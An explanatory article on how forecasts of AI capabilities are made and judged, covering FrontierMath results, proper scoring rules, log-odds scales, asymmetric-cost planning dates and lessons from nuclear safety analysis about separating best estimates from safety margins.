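# Conservative versus unbiased assumptions in forecasts of AI capabilities

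## What a capability forecast says and how it is judged

A capability forecast is a prediction, usually with probabilities, of what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do by some date, or when they will be able to do a given thing. Such forecasts come from expert surveys, forecasting tournaments, trend lines and mathematical models, and governments and companies use them to decide how soon to prepare. Forecasters often choose assumptions that make predicted progress slower than they actually expect. They may want to be careful, to be believed, or to distance themselves from AI hype. A conservative assumption is an input that a forecaster deliberately sets this way. Shading is moving an estimate out of caution rather than because of evidence. The best estimate is the forecast that the forecaster actually believes, with no margin added in either direction.

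People accused of hype can still greatly underestimate AI progress. In August 2025 Benjamin Todd, who writes about the arrival of advanced AI, joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts, members of the public and superforecasters every month. Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. One LEAP question concerned FrontierMath, a collection of several hundred very hard mathematics problems. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) recalls estimating that AI would solve 32% of the problems by the end of 2026, a higher figure than most of the panel gave. By September 2026 AI had solved 94%.

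The size of the miss depends on the version of FrontierMath. In June 2026 the research group that runs the benchmark released a corrected version after an audit found errors in 42% of the problems, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports higher scores across the board on the new version. Todd's 94% is very probably a score on the corrected problems. The panel's question, printed in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), is judged on the problems as they stood in April 2025. If most of the errors caused right answers to be marked wrong, no system could have scored 94% on that earlier version. But 32% was too low on the earlier version as well. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025, a year before Todd's date, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a score of 50% for an OpenAI model on the original problems.

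The benchmark was at least partly predictable. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for the end of 2025 in a different survey was 40%, and the result was 40.7%.

### What the forecast is about

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and the score is usually the share of tasks that a system gets right. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). The system being tested may write and run code, and it must stop after a million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. These conditions are part of what is being forecast. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, treats a score as the joint product of a model,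 a version of the test, a way of prompting, a computing budget, a marking procedure and a date. A larger computing budget may raise the score even if the model stays the same. If a forecast of "FrontierMath at 32%" doesn't specify these conditions, people can disagree about whether it came true.

A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. The best-known series comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Forecasters can predict when AI will reach a given horizon, or how long the horizon will be by a given date. A cautious forecaster gives a later date or a shorter horizon. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked in which year an AI model would reach 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030,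 the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. The institute also asked for the longest horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026. All three groups' medians fell between three and four hours, compared with 1.5 hours at the start.

Forecasters also predict revenue and adoption. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and Todd notes that they had passed $100 billion by July. The median LEAP expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030. Both revenue and adoption depend on prices, habits, law and how fast firms reorganise, as well as on what the systems can do, so a forecast of slow adoption can be right even if capabilities advance much faster than forecast that year.

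Forecasts for those two targets can differ by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. Their median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires deployment, was 2116. Anyone who quotes 2116 as the date for the first target makes the forecast look 69 years more cautious without having made any cautious assumption.

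### Medians and percentiles

Todd's 32% is a single number, which leaves out most of what a forecaster thinks. A probability distribution gives a fuller picture by spreading 100% of the forecaster's belief over the possible outcomes. LEAP asks forecasters for three points on this distribution: the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The forecaster thinks the outcome is equally likely to be above or below the 50th percentile, or median. The forecaster gives a 25% chance to an outcome below the 25th percentile and a 25% chance to one above the 75th, which leaves a 50% chance of an outcome between them.

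On the question about US working hours, the median expert's headline forecast for 2030 was 18%. The panel's typical 25th percentile was 9%, so the median expert also saw a 75% chance that the figure would be at least 9%. When Murphy and colleagues pooled all the experts' distributions, the middle half of the result ran from about 7% to 35%. Across all questions of this type, about half of the total spread came from the experts' own uncertainty and half from disagreement among them. A chart line marked "median expert" therefore makes the forecast look much more certain than most of the experts felt.

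For a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI will solve a given problem by 2030, the whole distribution shrinks to one probability.

### Four ways to describe the errors

A forecast's error is the forecast minus the outcome, and a forecaster's bias is the average of these signed errors. If a forecaster predicts scores of 30%, 50% and 60% on three benchmarks and the results are 40%, 60% and 70%, every error is −10 points, so the bias is −10 points. A colleague who predicts 30%, 60% and 80% for the same benchmarks has errors of −10, 0 and +10 points. These average zero, so the colleague has no bias, only noise, which is scatter around the average. When someone relies on many forecasts at once, the colleague's errors partly cancel, but the first forecaster's never do because they are all in the same direction.

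For forecasts of dates, a positive error means that progress was faster than forecast. For example, a forecast of 2030 for something that happens in 2027 has an error of +3 years.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives each of fifty events an 80% chance, about forty should occur. Real records are usually much shorter. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores ten forecasts, two in each of five fields such as mathematics and video. In each field, the author gave AI about an 80% chance of managing one task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing a harder one. If those probabilities are well calibrated, AI should manage about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones. But even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see all five of the 80% events happen about a third of the time (0.8 to the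 fifth power is 0.33) if the events were independent, and these are not, because they all depend on the same AI progress. Short records are therefore weak evidence of calibration, which is why Sarma and colleagues count the shortage of resolved forecasts, those whose outcome is known, among the field's main weaknesses.

Overconfidence means giving ranges that are too narrow, whether the medians are too high, too low or about right. People often confuse it with bias, which needs a different correction. Suppose a forecaster makes ten forecasts, each with an 80% range that extends five points either side of the median. The outcomes land between 6 and 14 points above the medians, 10 points above on average, so all ten fall outside their ranges. If the forecaster concludes that the ranges were too narrow and widens them to 13 points either side, nearly every outcome falls inside. But all ten are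 still above the median, where about five should be, and a reader who acts on the medians is no better off. Raising every median by 10 points instead would have put all ten outcomes within the original five-point margins, with no error larger than four points.

So "I'd better be less certain" is the wrong lesson to draw from a run of misses on the same side.

### A scale for percentages

Measuring bias in percentage points treats all two-point gains as equal, but going from 2% to 4% on a hard benchmark doubles the number of problems solved, while going from 50% to 52% barely changes it. Todd names this as one source of error in the early forecasts. Todd had been thinking of a rise from 2% to 4% as more like one from 10% to 12%, when it is proportionally the same as one from 10% to 20%.

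A score or probability of 60% can't double, so doubling can't measure improvement across the whole range. A common remedy is log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the score or probability written as a fraction. For 2%, the log-odds are ln(0.02/0.98) = −3.89.

| Score or probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| 2% | −3.89 |
| 4% | −3.18 |
| 10% | −2.20 |
| 19% | −1.45 |
| 32% | −0.75 |
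| 50% | 0 |
| 94% | +2.75 |

In log-odds, the step from 2% to 4% is 0.71 and the step from 10% to 19% is 0.75, so they are about equal. Near 0%, each doubling of the success rate adds almost the same amount. Near 100%, the rise from 96% to 98% is also a large step, because it halves the share of failures.

In these units, Todd's forecast of 32% was an expected gain of 0.70 over the best score in April 2025, which was 19%. When a model scored 50% on the original problems, the gain was 1.45, about twice the expected gain. In percentage points, the expected gain was 13 and the actual gain was 31. Comparing 94% with 32% mixes two versions of the test, so the resulting gap of 3.5 should not be used to calculate bias.

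Costa gives a small example of why the choice of scale matters, comparing six AI systems' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with their scores on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. A slope of 1 between the two sets of scores would mean that the new test shifts every system's score by the same amount. The slope was 0.98 in log-odds, 1.31 in raw percentages and 1.98 on a plain logarithmic scale. Six systems are little evidence, and Costa adds that a scale isn't uniquely right merely because it keeps scores between 0% and 100%.

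### Scoring that rewards honesty

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. It is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The logarithmic score is the simplest to write down. For a stated probability r, the score is ln(r) if the event happens and ln(1−r) if it doesn't. Scores are never positive, and closer to zero is better.

To see why it rewards honesty, let p be what the forecaster believes and r what the forecaster reports. The expected score is

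p·ln(r) + (1−p)·ln(1−r).

The expected score's slope as r changes is p/r − (1−p)/(1−r), which is zero only when r = p, and the score falls on both sides of that point. For a forecaster whose belief is 60%, the expected score is −0.673 for an honest report, −0.754 for a report of 40% and −0.778 for a report of 80%. A proper score penalizes small departures much less than large ones. Reporting 55% lowers the expected score by only 0.005, which is far too little to detect over a few dozen questions.

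A single outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by December 2027. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematical problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute listed in 2000. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, and Todd now calls the estimate "woefully off". If the question resolves as a yes, the logarithmic score for that forecast is ln(0.07), or −2.66, compared with −1.20 for a forecast of 30%. But events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 7% chance happen about one time in fourteen, so the low score counts against Todd only as part of a longer record.

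Percentiles need a different formula that works on the same principle. At the 25th percentile, LEAP's rule penalises a forecast more for being too high than for being too low. In the rule's standard form, the penalty is 0.75 per unit too high and 0.25 per unit too low. The expected penalty is therefore lowest at the value that the forecaster thinks the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below, which is what the question asked for. At the median, the two penalties are equal.

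All this assumes the forecaster wants a good expected score. Someone who fears looking foolish more than scoring badly has a reason to shade their forecast away from what they believe, whatever scoring formula is used.

### What "conservative" can mean

Forecasters use "conservative" in at least three senses. Suppose a forecaster privately expects a benchmark score of 60% next year. In one sense, a conservative forecast predicts slower progress than the forecaster believes is likely, such as a score of 45%, to be on the safe side. In another, it expresses uncertainty by keeping the central estimate at 60% and giving a range that is wide in both directions, such as 30% to 85%.

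A forecast can also be called "conservative" because the world it describes looks much like the present one, however likely or unlikely that world is. LEAP asked its experts to divide 100% between slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, where "slow" meant a plateau close to current abilities. On average they gave the slow scenario 28%. A commentator who predicted slow progress because it sounded cautious would therefore have been making a bold claim, one that the panel thought 72% likely to be wrong.

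Todd's 32% mainly reflects uncertainty. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between that trend and the older, slower one. Halfway is a defensible median for someone who really considers the two trends equally likely, though it may be a value that neither trend would produce. Nothing in Todd's account suggests that Todd lowered the number to be safe. Todd's actual beliefs underestimated the pace of progress, so a rule against shading forecasts would not have fixed the error.

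Below, "conservative" means leaning towards slower progress, unless the text specifies whose caution is meant. A safety engineer may use the word in the opposite sense, for the assumption that dangerous abilities will arrive early.

A forecast's range should be as wide as the forecaster's real uncertainty, and its tone is no evidence about whether it will come true. Forecasting slower progress than one expects is harder to judge, because it means publishing a number one doesn't believe, sometimes for respectable reasons. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters who care only about accuracy get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Most forecasters who shade their numbers also care about something else, often a margin of safety. They could put that margin into the planning assumption, which is the value a decision-maker acts on, and leave the forecast unchanged.

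## Separating the estimate from the safety margin

Suppose a report gives 2033 as the year when AI systems will be able to do most office jobs as well as the people who now hold them. That date could be the author's best estimate, a bound that the outcome will very probably stay within ("by 2033 at the latest"), or a planning assumption, the date by which a particular reader should be ready. A forecaster must decide which to produce before choosing any inputs, because an assumption that suits one can ruin another.

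### Telling which kind of number it is

If an author would change a forecast date because the consequences of being wrong had changed, even though the evidence hadn't, the date is a planning assumption. Otherwise, it can be classified by how likely the author thinks AI is to reach the capability before then. A probability of about 50% makes the date a best estimate, and 90% makes it a bound. An author who calls 2033 the expected date but sees a 70% chance of AI reaching the capability sooner has probably shaded the forecast toward too late a date.

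That last verdict is only probable, because "best estimate" is ambiguous. The Safety Case Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a guide for people who write safety arguments for British nuclear sites, notes that the phrase could refer to the mean, the median or the mode (the single most likely value). For dates, these can be years apart. Suppose a forecast has a 20th percentile of 2029, a median of 2033 and an 80th percentile of 2043. The long tail of late dates pulls the mean well past the median, so AI is more likely than not to arrive before the mean date, even if the author who reports it hasn't biased the estimate. Authors can prevent confusion by saying which average they used.

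Most readers can't ask the author what was meant, so they have to go by the wording. "At least", "no later than" and "even if" usually mark a bound, and "for planning purposes" marks a planning assumption. Percentiles are easier to classify. In the LEAP forecast of US working hours, the median of 18% is a best estimate, while the 25th percentile of 9% can serve as a weak bound.

Some published dates are illustrations. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025 as one plausible path, but many news outlets reported it as a prediction. By then, two of its authors had median forecasts of 2028 and 2031, both later than the year in which the scenario takes place.

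### Two cautious people and one bridge

The direction of a safety margin depends on which outcome it is meant to guard against. Yudkowsky (2001) illustrates this with a toll bridge in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, an early book-length work on building AI that stays beneficial to people. A cautious revenue forecaster assumes that half as many people as expected will drive across, while a cautious bridge designer assumes ten times the expected number, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks.

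If the best estimate is 10,000 vehicles a day, the lender plans for 5,000 and the engineer for 100,000. Their numbers differ by a factor of twenty, yet they can agree on how many vehicles to expect. But if the lender's 5,000 reaches the engineer labelled "traffic forecast", the engineer multiplies it by ten as usual and designs for 50,000. Although both people were being careful, the bridge has half the intended margin.

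Yudkowsky finds the same opposition in thinking about AI. A cautious futurist assumes that an AI system will take months or years to rise past human level and that someone can always shut down the first version, while a cautious designer of safeguards assumes that the rise will take weeks or hours and that the first version has to be right. Safeguards that hold against the faster and more powerful system will probably also hold against the slower one, much as a minivan can cross a bridge built for tanks, but safeguards designed for the slower system may not hold against the faster one.

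Yudkowsky concedes that a designer can pile up assumptions until the problem becomes impossible, and recommends overdesign especially where it takes little extra effort. He also concludes that stakes should help decide which scenarios to prepare for. By simple multiplication, a 0.1% chance of an event that affects billions of people matters as much as the certainty of one that affects a few million, though he doesn't follow that arithmetic strictly. High stakes can justify more preparation for the event, but they don't raise its probability above 0.1%.

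Yudkowsky also thought a very fast rise in capabilities was the most likely outcome, but he presented this belief separately from the claim that such a rise is the cautious case to design for, so a reader can reject the belief and still accept the design rule.

Someone can therefore make cautious predictions but incautious decisions. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many experts said that evidence that masks helped was lacking, and did not suggest wearing them anyway. It was a cautious prediction not to claim a benefit. But a mask costs little, so where masks were available, the cautious decision was arguably to wear one until better evidence arrived. An AI researcher can make a similar mistake by forecasting modest effects because large ones sound extravagant, and then preparing only for modest effects. If the researcher also sees a 10% chance of disaster, the modest forecast isn't enough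 to decide what to prepare for.

This diagnosis doesn't fit everyone who forecasts modest effects. Many machine-learning researchers distrust abstract arguments that they can't check against data. They didn't estimate 50%, lower it to 10% to sound sober and then stop worrying. Some may have no settled probability, even if they give one in a survey. Telling these people to remove their safety margin achieves nothing, because they never added one. Experiments are more likely to persuade them than an explanation of bias.

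Both groups publish late dates or small probabilities. If asked in confidence what they really expect, people who shade their forecasts would give an earlier date than the one they published, while people who distrust the argument would give the same date. Surveys that collect only a single number from each person can't be used to work out the size of each group, or how much of the field's apparent caution is shading.

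### What a slow assumption can prove

A deliberately slow assumption about the pace of AI progress is useful for testing a conclusion. If the conclusion still holds under that assumption, it doesn't depend on optimism about how fast progress will be.

Suppose the best AI system has a time horizon of four hours, and a forecaster expects the horizon to double every six months. In three years it would reach 256 hours. A company wants to know whether to prepare for systems that can complete a full eight-hour day's work unaided. Expecting objections, the forecaster assumes a doubling time of a year instead, which gives 32 hours, so the company should still prepare. The horizon would fall short of eight hours only if it took more than three years to double. That break-even figure is more useful to a sceptical reader than the slow case, because the reader can compare it directly with their own estimate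 of the doubling time.

Assuming slow AI progress is a hard test of the claim that we should prepare now, but a very easy test of the claim that we can safely wait three years. To test whether waiting is safe, the forecaster would have to assume faster progress than expected. Nuclear engineers face the same difficulty. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2019 guide, *Deterministic Safety Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, warns that one set of cautious inputs may not give cautious results for every safety criterion, and tells analysts to choose the inputs separately for each.

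A conclusion that fails the test may still be true. Suppose a second company cares about projects that take a person 160 hours, about a month of work. The slow case falls short of that length, and the expected case exceeds it. The company learns from the slow case only that its decision depends on the pace of progress, so it needs the full range of possible outcomes and their probabilities.

The second company may instead see only the number 32. A summary shortens the forecaster's "at least 32 hours, even on slow assumptions" to "32 hours", which turns a sound lower bound into a false estimate, and a news story then reports that "experts expect 32 hours". The second company reads the story and shelves its plans, even though the forecaster expected 256 hours, which is eight times as long and comfortably past the company's threshold.

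In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated when developers could afford to train transformative AI. She based the computation required on comparisons with the human brain and with evolution, which she called "biological anchors". Some readers treat the report as a bound, meaning that by the year developers can afford the computation a given anchor implies, the probability of such AI should be at least fairly high. On that reading, someone who expects AI sooner for unrelated reasons has no cause to change their mind. Critics objected that a huge, careful report gives its dates authority whatever its caveats. They seem right about how people read, which is a reason to print "at least" next to the number every time.

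### Choosing a date when the two mistakes cost different amounts

Planning assumptions need their own calculation, and the simplest version takes only a few lines. Let T be the year when AI reaches the capability and d the year by which a planner will be ready for it. F(d) is the forecast probability that AI arrives by year d. Each year of being unprepared costs a, and each year of having prepared too early costs b. The planner's expected cost is

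C(d) = a·E[max(d − T, 0)] + b·E[max(T − d, 0)],

where E stands for the average over the forecast's possible arrival dates.

Now delay readiness by a small amount. If AI has already arrived, which has probability F(d), the delay adds cost at the rate a. If it hasn't, which has probability 1 − F(d), the delay saves cost at the rate b. So the slope of the expected cost is

C′(d) = a·F(d) − b·(1 − F(d)).

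When d is early, F(d) is small, the slope is negative and waiting pays. When d is late, the slope is positive and waiting hurts. The cheapest date lies where the slope is zero:

F(d) = b/(a + b).

Only the ratio of the two costs matters. Here is what the rule gives for the forecast with percentiles at 2029, 2033 and 2043.

| Relative costs | Chance of AI arriving first that the planner should accept | Year to plan for |
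|---|---|---|
| Being unprepared costs four times as much (a = 4b) | 20% | 2029 |
| Equal costs (a = b) | 50% | 2033 |
| Preparing early costs four times as much (b = 4a) | 80% | 2043 |

The first row might describe a labour ministry that has to set up income support before large numbers of office workers lose their jobs. The last might describe a company that would have to replace working computer systems with equipment that will soon be obsolete. Both accept every number in the forecast, but their dates are fourteen years apart because they face different losses from acting too early or too late. Arguing about whether AI will "really" come in 2029 or 2043 would waste their time.

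The rule assumes that a second year of being unprepared does as much harm as the first. This is wrong for some dangers, where being a month late may be nearly as bad as being ten years late. A planner facing such a danger should decide directly what probability of being late is tolerable and read the corresponding date off the forecast.

### What a hidden four years does

Suppose the forecaster thinks these dates sound alarming and quietly adds four years to each. The published percentiles are now 2033, 2037 and 2047. The ministry follows the rule and plans for the 20th percentile, 2033. It believes it has a 20% chance of being late, but the chance is 50% because 2033 is the forecaster's real median.

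The slope formula gives a rough estimate of this loss. With a = 4b, each year of delay adds 5b·F(d) − b to the expected cost. If the real probability rises evenly from 20% to 50% between 2029 and 2033, it averages 35%, so each year of delay adds 0.75b and the four years add 3b. That equals the cost of preparing three years too early, and the ministry has no way of finding out why it incurs this loss.

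The company suffers less, planning for 2047 instead of 2043. If the real probability keeps rising no faster than its average of three percentage points a year over the previous decade, the company's extra expected cost is at most 1.2a, or about 1.2 years' worth of its less costly mistake. But the company's caution is now counted twice, because the rule already accounted for its reason to wait before the forecaster added another four years on its behalf.

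So the same shading wiped out the ministry's safety margin and enlarged the company's. Shading towards slower progress does the most damage to readers who most fear being unprepared, and forecasts of dangerous capabilities are often made for those readers.

A forecaster worried about safety might instead shade towards faster progress, moving every date two years earlier so that governments take notice. The ministry would then plan for 2027 and pay for two more years of readiness than its own fear of being late justified.

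Readers could undo the shading only if they knew its size. If a ministry wrongly suspects that an unshaded forecast of 2029 includes an extra four years, it will subtract them and plan for a year that has already passed, 2025.

### When a biased report can be the right one

Econometrics offers a respectable case for building the safety margin into the forecast itself. Granger (2001), in *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function*, a reprint of a 1969 paper, points out that standard prediction theory assigns the same cost to an overestimate and an equal underestimate, while in business and economics these costs often differ. As a practical fix, useful though not optimal, Granger suggests adding a constant to the prediction in the direction of the less costly error.

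Zellner (1986), in *Biased Predictors, Rationality and the Evaluation of Forecasts*, worked out an example in which errors on one side cost almost exponentially more as they grow, while errors on the other side cost only about proportionally more. The forecast with the lowest expected cost is then deliberately off-centre. Christoffersen and Diebold (1997), in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, extended the analysis. One of their cases charges a fixed amount per unit on each side, and its solution is the planner's rule above. (Their letters are the other way round, so the formula reads a/(a + b).)

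On this account, if a labour ministry analyst's boss wants a single date and will act on it directly, the analyst should answer "2029". The two have the same stake in whether the date is too early or too late, and the biased answer serves them better. The date is a planning assumption, and it does no harm as long as it stays inside the ministry and is labelled as one.

Christoffersen and Diebold show that the right amount of bias depends on how uncertain the forecast is, and that a constant margin can do worse than none. Suppose the uncertainty about a date follows a normal distribution, and each year of being unprepared does four times as much harm as each year of being early. The planner should then aim 0.84 standard deviations before the mean. If the standard deviation is five years, the margin is 4.2 years. If better evidence later cuts the standard deviation to one year, the right margin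 falls to about ten months. A planner who keeps the 4.2-year margin now has an expected harm of 4.2b, where b is the harm from being one year early, compared with 1.4b for the right margin and 2.0b for no margin.

AI forecasters deal with both kinds of uncertainty, often in the same document. They may be able to predict next year's benchmark score to within ten points but the date of full office automation only to within a decade or two, so no single conservative adjustment can suit both forecasts.

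Public AI forecasts also rarely meet the condition that makes bias optimal, which is that the same errors do the same harm to the forecaster and the user. Ministries, companies, investors and students choosing a degree all read the same forecast, and the example above shows that two of them can reasonably want dates fourteen years apart. The forecaster usually doesn't know how much each error would hurt them, and may have different concerns, for example if a date that proves too early is more embarrassing than one that proves too late. A modeller may also combine a published date that was shaded for caution with several other cautious inputs, and their effects can multiply.

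A later paper, *Outline of forecast theory using generalized cost functions* (Granger, 1999), concludes that the forecaster needs to supply the whole predicted distribution, except in a very limited class of situations. This fits the situation here much better than a constant margin, because every reader can then apply their own cost function, including readers the forecaster doesn't know.

Old forecasts are also harder to judge when errors in one direction do more harm than errors in the other. Zellner discusses a review of American economic forecasters, almost all of whom had underestimated inflation, while most had overestimated growth. The pattern might be peculiar to the period, it might reflect poor reasoning, or the forecasters might have sensibly chosen to bias their forecasts. Zellner points out that the errors alone can't show which explanation is right. If one assumes the bias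 was chosen, one can work backwards to how much worse the forecasters considered one kind of error than the other. In Zellner's formula, an average error of −3 points with a forecast variance of 25 would imply that overshooting by ten points is about five times as bad as undershooting by ten. But a forecaster who simply misjudged the trend could produce the same average error.

Todd's forecasts of AI progress were too low but show no sign of deliberate shading, so the second explanation fits better. In general, readers can tell which explanation applies only if forecasters record, when they make a forecast, whether they added a margin and how large it was.

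### How nuclear engineers moved the margin

Nuclear safety analysts have already had a version of this argument. Their cautious assumptions err towards danger, for instance by assuming a hotter reactor or a larger radiation dose, so their history doesn't support erring towards slow AI progress. But it does show how a profession can take a safety margin out of the estimate without giving it up.

Early reactor safety analysts commonly chose unfavourable values for everything, including the physics in their computer models, according to the IAEA. This simplified the work and made up for what they didn't know. Decades of experiments then improved the models. In September 1988 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission changed its rules for analysing accidents in which a reactor loses its coolant. In the final rule (Federal Register, 1988), the Commission explained that real temperatures would be much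 lower than the approved methods calculated. It thought that these cautious but inaccurate methods might lead to worse cooling systems and operating procedures.

The new rule let plant owners use a realistic model if they also estimated its uncertainty. One commissioner had asked whether the rule should explicitly require additional conservatism. The Commission declined because that would defeat the purpose of a realistic evaluation. Most commenters on the question said that the uncertainty evaluation already contained a margin. Owners could also keep using the old method, and the current regulations in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal rules, still allow both.

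Engineers call the newer approach "best estimate plus uncertainty". The analyst gives each important input a realistic range, with probabilities, instead of a single worst-case value. A computer then simulates the accident many times, drawing the inputs from their ranges. The analyst applies the margin at the end, when comparing the spread of results with the safety limit. The IAEA describes the typical requirement as at least 95% confidence that at least 95% of results meet the limit. Under one simple method, 59 random runs that all pass are enough. If fewer than 95% of possible runs met the limit, the chance of 59 passes in a row would be below 0.95 to the 59th power, or about 4.8%.

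The IAEA now calls the fully cautious approach "rarely used", and its reasons also apply outside nuclear engineering. Cautious inputs can cancel each other out, so the result may not be cautious. They can also hide important effects or change the order in which events seem to happen. An analyst who has only the cautious run can't detect these problems, so the IAEA advises checking important cases against a best-estimate run.

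In one example from the Safety Case Forum, analysts overestimated the radiation from fuel on a ramp, and the site installed an interlock to keep people out whenever fuel was present. When staff tested it with real fuel, the door still opened. The interlock worked, but the fuel gave off too little radiation to trip it or to be of real concern. In another example, designers worried about overheating gave a tank four cooling coils, which overcooled it. Operators took two coils out of service, which created a new hazard. An idle coil could have leaked and filled with radioactive liquid, which could then have flowed out past the shielding when someone reopened the coil.

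A third example shows that a forecast labelled "best estimate" can still contain cautious assumptions. One nuclear operator routinely calculated both a worst-case dose and a best-estimate dose, and for doses inside the body the two differed by a factor of around 200. When the operator reviewed the assumptions, it found that many of those behind the best estimate were cautious, and that the best estimate was already about as cautious as the final answer needed to be. The guide sensibly recommends that the document itself identify every cautious or optimistic assumption, including those adopted just to save work. An AI forecaster who leaves out the effect of AI on AI research because it is hard to model has made an assumption to save work, and readers will want to know whether it makes the forecast date earlier or later.

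The 1988 rule's approach to reporting errors is also worth copying. Some in the industry wanted to report a significant error in a model only if it made the plant look safer than it was. The Commission required reports of errors in both directions, because any large error casts doubt on the whole model. It also refused to let errors offset each other. Two corrections of 40°F in opposite directions count as 80°F, which is over the 50°F reporting threshold, even though the calculated temperature hasn't changed. A forecaster who announces every correction that makes AI progress look slower, but withholds those that make it look faster, would fail this standard even if the headline date didn't change.

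The comparison is imperfect because nuclear analysts can test their models against experiments. Even so, the IAEA still accepts the fully cautious approach where scientific knowledge and experimental support are limited, as they largely are in long-range AI forecasting. A 95% figure from a model of AI progress would mostly reflect the input ranges its author chose, and running the model 59,000 times instead of 59 would not change that.

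But even under IAEA's exception, analysts choose values that are unfavourable for a named safety limit. Someone worried about dangerous AI capabilities would therefore have to assume that they arrive early, so the exception doesn't justify slow assumptions by default. And an AI forecaster can separate the estimate from the margin without any experiments. For the office-work forecast, the forecaster might publish: "Median 2033, 20th percentile 2029, 80th percentile 2043, no margin added." The ministry would then write in its plan: "Ready by 2029, because we judge a year of being unprepared to be four times as bad as a year of being early." If the ministry later decides that the two are about equally bad, it can move its date to 2033 without a new forecast.

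## Deciding whether to assume slower progress by default

A forecaster who keeps safety margins out of the estimate may still think an honest estimate of AI progress should lean toward slower progress. People usually defend this default in four ways: radical claims need strong evidence, past predictions of AI failed, nobody should extend a trend they can't explain, and false alarms make people less likely to listen to later warnings. Some of these are reasons to expect slower progress, but others justify only a wider range or more careful wording.

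### Radical claims and the burden of proof

In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, defended a forecast that many people find too wild to take seriously. He gave at least a 10% chance that AI able to automate essentially all the human work behind scientific and technological progress would be developed by 2036, rising to about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

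Karnofsky suspects that the "too wild" reaction usually rests on a simple comparison. When a founder says a startup will be the next Google, the listener thinks of the huge number of startups that never came close. This gives the listener a starting probability, or prior, which evidence has to raise. On this reading, the burden of proof is the calculable distance between the prior and the claim.

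If humanity's future is about as long as its past, there will be at least 1,000 centuries in all, so one possible prior is that an average century has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important. Karnofsky puts the chance for this century at 15% to 30%.

His colleague Tom Davidson reached a very different prior by asking what someone could predict about human-level AI knowing only how long people had been trying to build it, how much they had invested, and that they hadn't succeeded. Under the simplest rule of this kind, the chance of success in the next m years after n years of failure is m/(n + m + 1). The field is usually dated from 1956, so 65 years of failure give a chance of 15/81, or 19%, for the period from 2021 to 2036. After 10,000 years of failure, the chance of success over the next 15 years would be 0.15%. Davidson's more elaborate methods gave best guesses of 8%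 by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100.

Evidence for a claim raises its probability, p, by multiplying the odds, p/(1−p). The multiplier is how many times as likely the evidence is when the claim is true as when it is false.

| Claim | Prior | Karnofsky's probability | Multiplier needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI by 2036 | 8% | at least 10% | at least 1.3 |
| Advanced AI by 2060 | 13% | 50% | 6.7 |
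| Advanced AI by 2100 | 20% | 67% | 8 |
| This is the most important century | 0.1% | 15–30% | about 180–430 |

Davidson's priors are for a slightly different kind of AI than Karnofsky's, so the first three multipliers are rough. Still, 8 is a modest multiplier to require and 180 is a large one, so most of the argument is about which prior to use. Karnofsky replies to the century count that this century already looks unusual for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history. He also distrusts any rule so general that it would reliably mislead the people who do live in the most important century.

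Sceptics have a better case about forecasts for the near future. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two hundred years, and Karnofsky acknowledges that this record makes him especially doubtful of transformative AI by 2036.

The burden of proof can therefore shift a forecast's central estimate, but only once, through the prior. A forecaster who starts at 8%, moves to 20% after weighing the evidence, and then publishes 10% because "extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence" has counted the same doubt twice. Many capability forecasts also aren't radical. If a benchmark score rose by 20 points last year, the burden of proof falls on someone who predicts no rise this year.

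### Past predictions that failed

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts' dates were similar to non-experts', and over a third of the predictors expected it 15 to 25 years after they made their prediction. If people predict the same wait whatever year it is, their dates contain little information about when human-level AI will arrive.

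In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec forecast that by about 2010 supercomputers would perform ten trillion operations a second, his estimate for the human brain, and that human-level AI would follow around then. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, notes that the hardware arrived in 2008, two years early. Human-level AI did not arrive with it, and the forecast failed because nobody knew how much computing power it would take at a given level of knowledge about how minds work.

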